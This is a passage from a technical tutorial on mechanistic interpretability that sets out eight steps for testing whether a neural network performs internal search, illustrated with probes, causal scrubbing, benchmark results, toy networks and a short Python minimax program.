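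The causal model that a network is compared with also has to include the step in dispute. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes multiple-choice questions with four options. Their causal model for these questions has a variable for the position of the right answer, but a lookup table supplies its value, because they wanted to study how language models retrieve an option after finding its position. Even a perfect match with this model would not show whether a network had scored the four options.

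### Step 2: Fix the mapping in advance

If any reversible mapping is allowed, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions counts as implementing the search and both rivals. So before seeing any results, the researcher should choose the layers, the type of map, and the number of coordinates each variable may occupy. The network's own parts, such as neurons or channels, are a sensible place to start. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding whether to require a linear map based on whether there is reason to think the network in question stores the relevant features linearly. A researcher who finds nothing can try a more flexible map, but should report the change and repeat every later test with the new map.

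More flexible maps usually score higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on MIB in which one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. For the variable that records a city's continent in a Llama model, the best score rose from 83% to 89%. The organizers welcomed the gain but warned that "more controls are needed", because the map might have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

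### Step 3: Find the candidates, scores and comparison separately

A network can represent candidates without scoring them, or score them without comparing the scores, so a claim of internal search needs separate evidence for the candidates, the scores and the comparison. Researchers usually begin with probes, but a probe can learn a task itself rather than read the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this.

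Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

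| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest one could have memorized nearly everything.

Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had seemed highly selective by other measures still got 74.48% of the random labels right. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain the information needed for a random task. A hidden state that preserves the identity of each word does contain that information. This is a particular concern for transformers, which seem to preserve their whole input.

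The control also has to rule out the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main experiments outperformed it.

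A test for search needs a similar control. A probe could predict the rejected option's score fairly well from the network's choice alone, so the researcher should shuffle those scores only among inputs that lead to the same choice. A probe that detects only the choice will then do equally well on the real and shuffled scores.

After finding a supposed score, the researcher should check whether that location instead holds the values from which a later layer could compute the score. Overwriting only the copy of v1 revealed this in the copying network. The researcher can find the comparison by looking for the first layer where raising one option's score cancels the effect of raising the other's.

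### Step 4: Raise the score of a rejected option

Raising the score of a rejected plan is the most direct test of whether a network chooses by score, since a network with only one plan has no rejected plan whose score could be raised.

In the game of left and right, 60 pairs of base and source inputs let us raise a rejected score from 0 to 1. The search should change its answer for 48 of them. For the other 12, right only ties with left, so the answer should stay "left". If the options have a wider range of scores, the researcher should also try increases too small to change the choice.

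Both the computing network and the copying network give the predicted answer all 60 times. The copying network passes because overwriting its copies has the same effect as changing its input, so passing this test is not enough without the checks in step 3.

If each score must have its own group of units, the table network is correct in at most 30 of the 60 cases. It is correct in 30 of the 48 cases where we raise the score of "right", and in none of the 12 where we raise the score of "left". It gets those 30 only because the units we copy in store the answer "right", so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the network does half of a search.

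### Change what shouldn't matter

A claim about a network's algorithm also implies that many changes to the network's activations should have no effect. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests all of these changes at once, working backward from the output. If a part of the network represents some value under the hypothesis, the method replaces that part's activation with one from a random input for which the value is the same. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. A score of 100% means that it does, and 0% means that it does no better than if the correct answers had been shuffled.

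Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial accounts of how it works scored 88% and 84%, and the full account scored 72%. A simple account of how another small model continues repeated sequences scored 35%, but adding more pathways to the account raised its score to 86%.

Such numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose we wrongly claim that the table network stores the score of right in the four units whose patterns end in 11, and the score of left in the other twelve. After scrubbing, the network answers correctly on an average of 14.5 of the 16 inputs. Shuffled answers would match the correct ones on an average of 11.125. If we use accuracy instead of Redwood's measure of error, this false claim scores (14.5 − 11.125) / (16 − 11.125), or 69%.

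One of the method's authors later commented that they had thought they knew how to interpret these scores but were actually "pretty confused about this". The original post also lists ways a bad hypothesis can pass. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. A hypothesis can also score too well if it omits a mechanism that suppresses another. Scrubbing is therefore more useful for rejecting hypotheses than for confirming them.

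### Step 5: Compare the score with baselines

An unaltered network matched the search in 90.6% of the swaps of left's score, so the researcher should report separately the cases where the swap should change the answer. As another baseline, the researcher should train a new map on an untrained network of the same design, using the same amount of data, because flexible maps have scored perfectly on networks that had learned nothing.

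The next test uses a variable that the network has no reason to compute with. For a chess network, one could train the map to make the choice of move depend on whether the number of pawns is odd. If that works as well as it does for the supposed score, the map is probably creating the connection between the score and the move rather than finding it in the network.

Work on the carry in addition shows why this baseline matters. Mueller and colleagues' best rotation for finding a carry in Llama scored 65%, while copying the entire hidden state scored 45%. They wrote that beating their baselines would take real progress, and hoped that more complex maps might succeed. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues found the carry with slightly more flexible maps, but their further tests suggested that the maps had picked out a parasite feature. The result would still have scored well on a leaderboard based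 only on intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

Testing the method on a network whose algorithm is known also helps. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a particular set of connections, then checked how well several methods ranked those connections above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings averaged 0.44. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly scored only 0.28, below the random average. The researchers suggest that this method may have scored poorly because it used fewer examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together.

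None of MIB's tasks requires a search, so a researcher who wants to test a method for detecting search could build one network that searches and another that looks up the same answers, then check that the method can tell them apart.

### Step 6: Try new inputs, larger problems and other goals

The researcher should now freeze the map and write down predictions for cases not used to train it. MIB does some of this by keeping a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects absent from the public data. For a search, the new cases should include unfamiliar options and larger problems. They should also include a changed objective, since two searches with different objectives can agree on every familiar input.

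Correctly predicting a network's mistake is especially good evidence for an explanation. The author who doubted causal scrubbing scores proposed judging explanations by their uses, such as finding inputs that make a network fail. For example, the formula in the computing network's hidden units correctly predicts that the network will choose the wrong side for some fractional outcomes.

### Step 7: Report how much the mapping computes

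A map that performs the search itself can make almost any network appear to search. The simplest check is to train the same kind of map to find the scores in the network's input. If it finds them as well there as in the tenth layer, the first ten layers have probably not computed them.

The researcher should also report results for maps of several sizes, because Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. For probes, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines the two by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels with the probe's help. A probe that has to memorize a lot scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

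### Step 8: Claim no more than the tests support

A probe that predicts a score better than it performs on its control task supports the claim that a layer contains information about that score. Interventions can show that the network uses this information. Only experiments that change the scores of rejected options, with suitable baselines, support the claim that the network chooses by comparing scores. To say what the network is searching for, the researcher also needs the tests with new cases and objectives.

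Claims that a part is necessary also need care. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six circuits, or sets of connections that supposedly produce a behavior. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, so those circuits included unnecessary connections. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a part is unnecessary. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs it, because the same information may survive elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe after the deletion.

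Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong alignments can miss a structure that is there. Failing to find search with the alignments tested is therefore usually not enough to conclude that the network doesn't search.

### The three small networks

For the small networks, the alternatives to minimax are the friendly search and a lookup procedure. The mapping is allowed to assign each score its own group of units, but not to re-describe those units in new coordinates.

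| Step | Computing network | Copying network | Table network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals | Lookup and friendly search | Same | Same |
| 2. Mapping | One unit per score | Two units per score | No separate groups that each determine a score |
| 3. Parts | Two scores, compared by the output unit | Copies of the inputs, then stored answers | Stored answers |
| 4. Rejected score raised | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | At most 30 of 60 |
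| 5. Baselines | Unaltered: 12 of 60. Untrained: can't test | Same | Same |
| 6. New cases | Scores fractional outcomes, but by the wrong formula. A friend requires two new biases | Often defaults to "left". With ten outcomes a side, a friend requires 1,022 new answers (2,044 if ties must still go left) | Same as copying network |
| 7. Work left for the mapping, with ten outcomes a side | Read one unit | Check ten copied values | Find the active unit among 1,048,576, then check ten digits |
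| 8. Claim | Compares a score for each side | Copies its input, then looks up the answer | Looks up the answer |

Only the computing network passes, and only for a modest claim. When outcomes are 0 or 1, it scores each side by its worse outcome and compares the scores. The fractional outcomes show that this is not its objective in general.

The copying network's perfect result in step 4 is misleading on its own. The network fails because its supposed scores are copies of the input, and the mapping still has to compute all the scores.

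The table network's failure in step 4 depends on the mapping we chose. If we had allowed all linear maps, the table that stores margins would have matched the search in all 60 cases, though it would still have done badly in steps 6 and 7.

We can't run all of the tests here. The game has only sixteen inputs, and we used all of them to describe the networks, so none are left to hold out. Nobody trained these networks, so there is no untrained version to compare them with and no learned map that could have memorized its examples. The scores are always 0 or 1, so we can't check that a small increase in a score leaves the choice unchanged.

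### What the tests cost in a large model

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the size of a network. Measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes about one run per connection, which Mueller and colleagues found impractical for larger models. Faster methods estimate all the effects from a few runs, but less accurately. Causal scrubbing can take even more computation because it follows each path through the network separately. A network with ten layers of two parts each, fully connected, already has 1,024 paths. Researchers can reduce the computation by testing a random sample of cases and by concentrating on those where the search explanation and its rivals predict different results.

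A researcher with access to a model's internals can write down the rivals, fix the mapping and run the baselines. The main obstacle is finding the scores. In the Sokoban network, researchers already know where the network represents competing paths, so they could strengthen a losing path by small amounts and record when the network switches to it. Nobody has isolated a score for each option in chess networks or language models. If a language model writes out its search, researchers can instead edit its written assessment of a rejected move, but this tests only the written search.

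The author who reviewed causal scrubbing is more pessimistic, and doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. They don't expect interpretability research to do so either. Redwood Research gave up this line of work a few months after the post, partly because of its poor results. This is a serious warning for anyone hoping to explain a large model completely. But a claim of search is narrower, because it concerns how one choice depends on a few scores. Researchers could establish this while much of the model remained unexplained.

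### Would ordinary software pass?

One might object that these standards are so strict that even a program written to search would fail them. Here is such a program for the game, in the language Python:

```python
def choose(left, right):
    left_score = min(left)
    right_score = min(right)
    if right_score > left_score:
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

The rivals are the same as before. To specify the mapping, we can have the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, record where it keeps each variable. (Python normally runs differently, but one could write the same program in a language that uses a compiler.) The scores may move around in the computer's memory, but we can use the record to find them at each moment, so the mapping only has to read them.

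Suppose the outcomes are 0 and 1 on the left and 1 and 1 on the right. We pause the program just before the comparison, when the scores are 0 and 1. If we raise the left score to 1, the program answers "left". If we raise it only to 0.5, the program still answers "right". Overwriting an unrelated number in memory, such as the time of day, doesn't change the choice.

The program also handles ten outcomes per side and the fractional outcomes that the computing network failed on. We can make it search for someone whose friend picks the outcome by replacing "min" with "max" in two places. So it passes every step that applies to it, and we can say it compares two options by their worst outcomes.

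A faster version of the program could fail a careless test. Suppose it stops examining the right side as soon as it finds an outcome no better than the left score. With 0.5 and 0.5 on the left and 0.2 and 0.9 on the right, it stops at 0.2. Raising the right score after that doesn't change the choice, because the program has already rejected the right side. We have to include the early stop in the causal model and intervene sooner. If we change the 0.2 to 0.7 as the program reads it, the program goes on to read the 0.9, gives the right side a score of 0.7 and chooses "right".

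Some software that comes from a search should fail a test for internal search. If a programmer writes fixed outcomes into the source code, the compiler may make the choice in advance and produce a program that only prints "right". The finished program has no scores to change because the compiler has already compared the options, as a bottle cap's designer has already compared the shapes.
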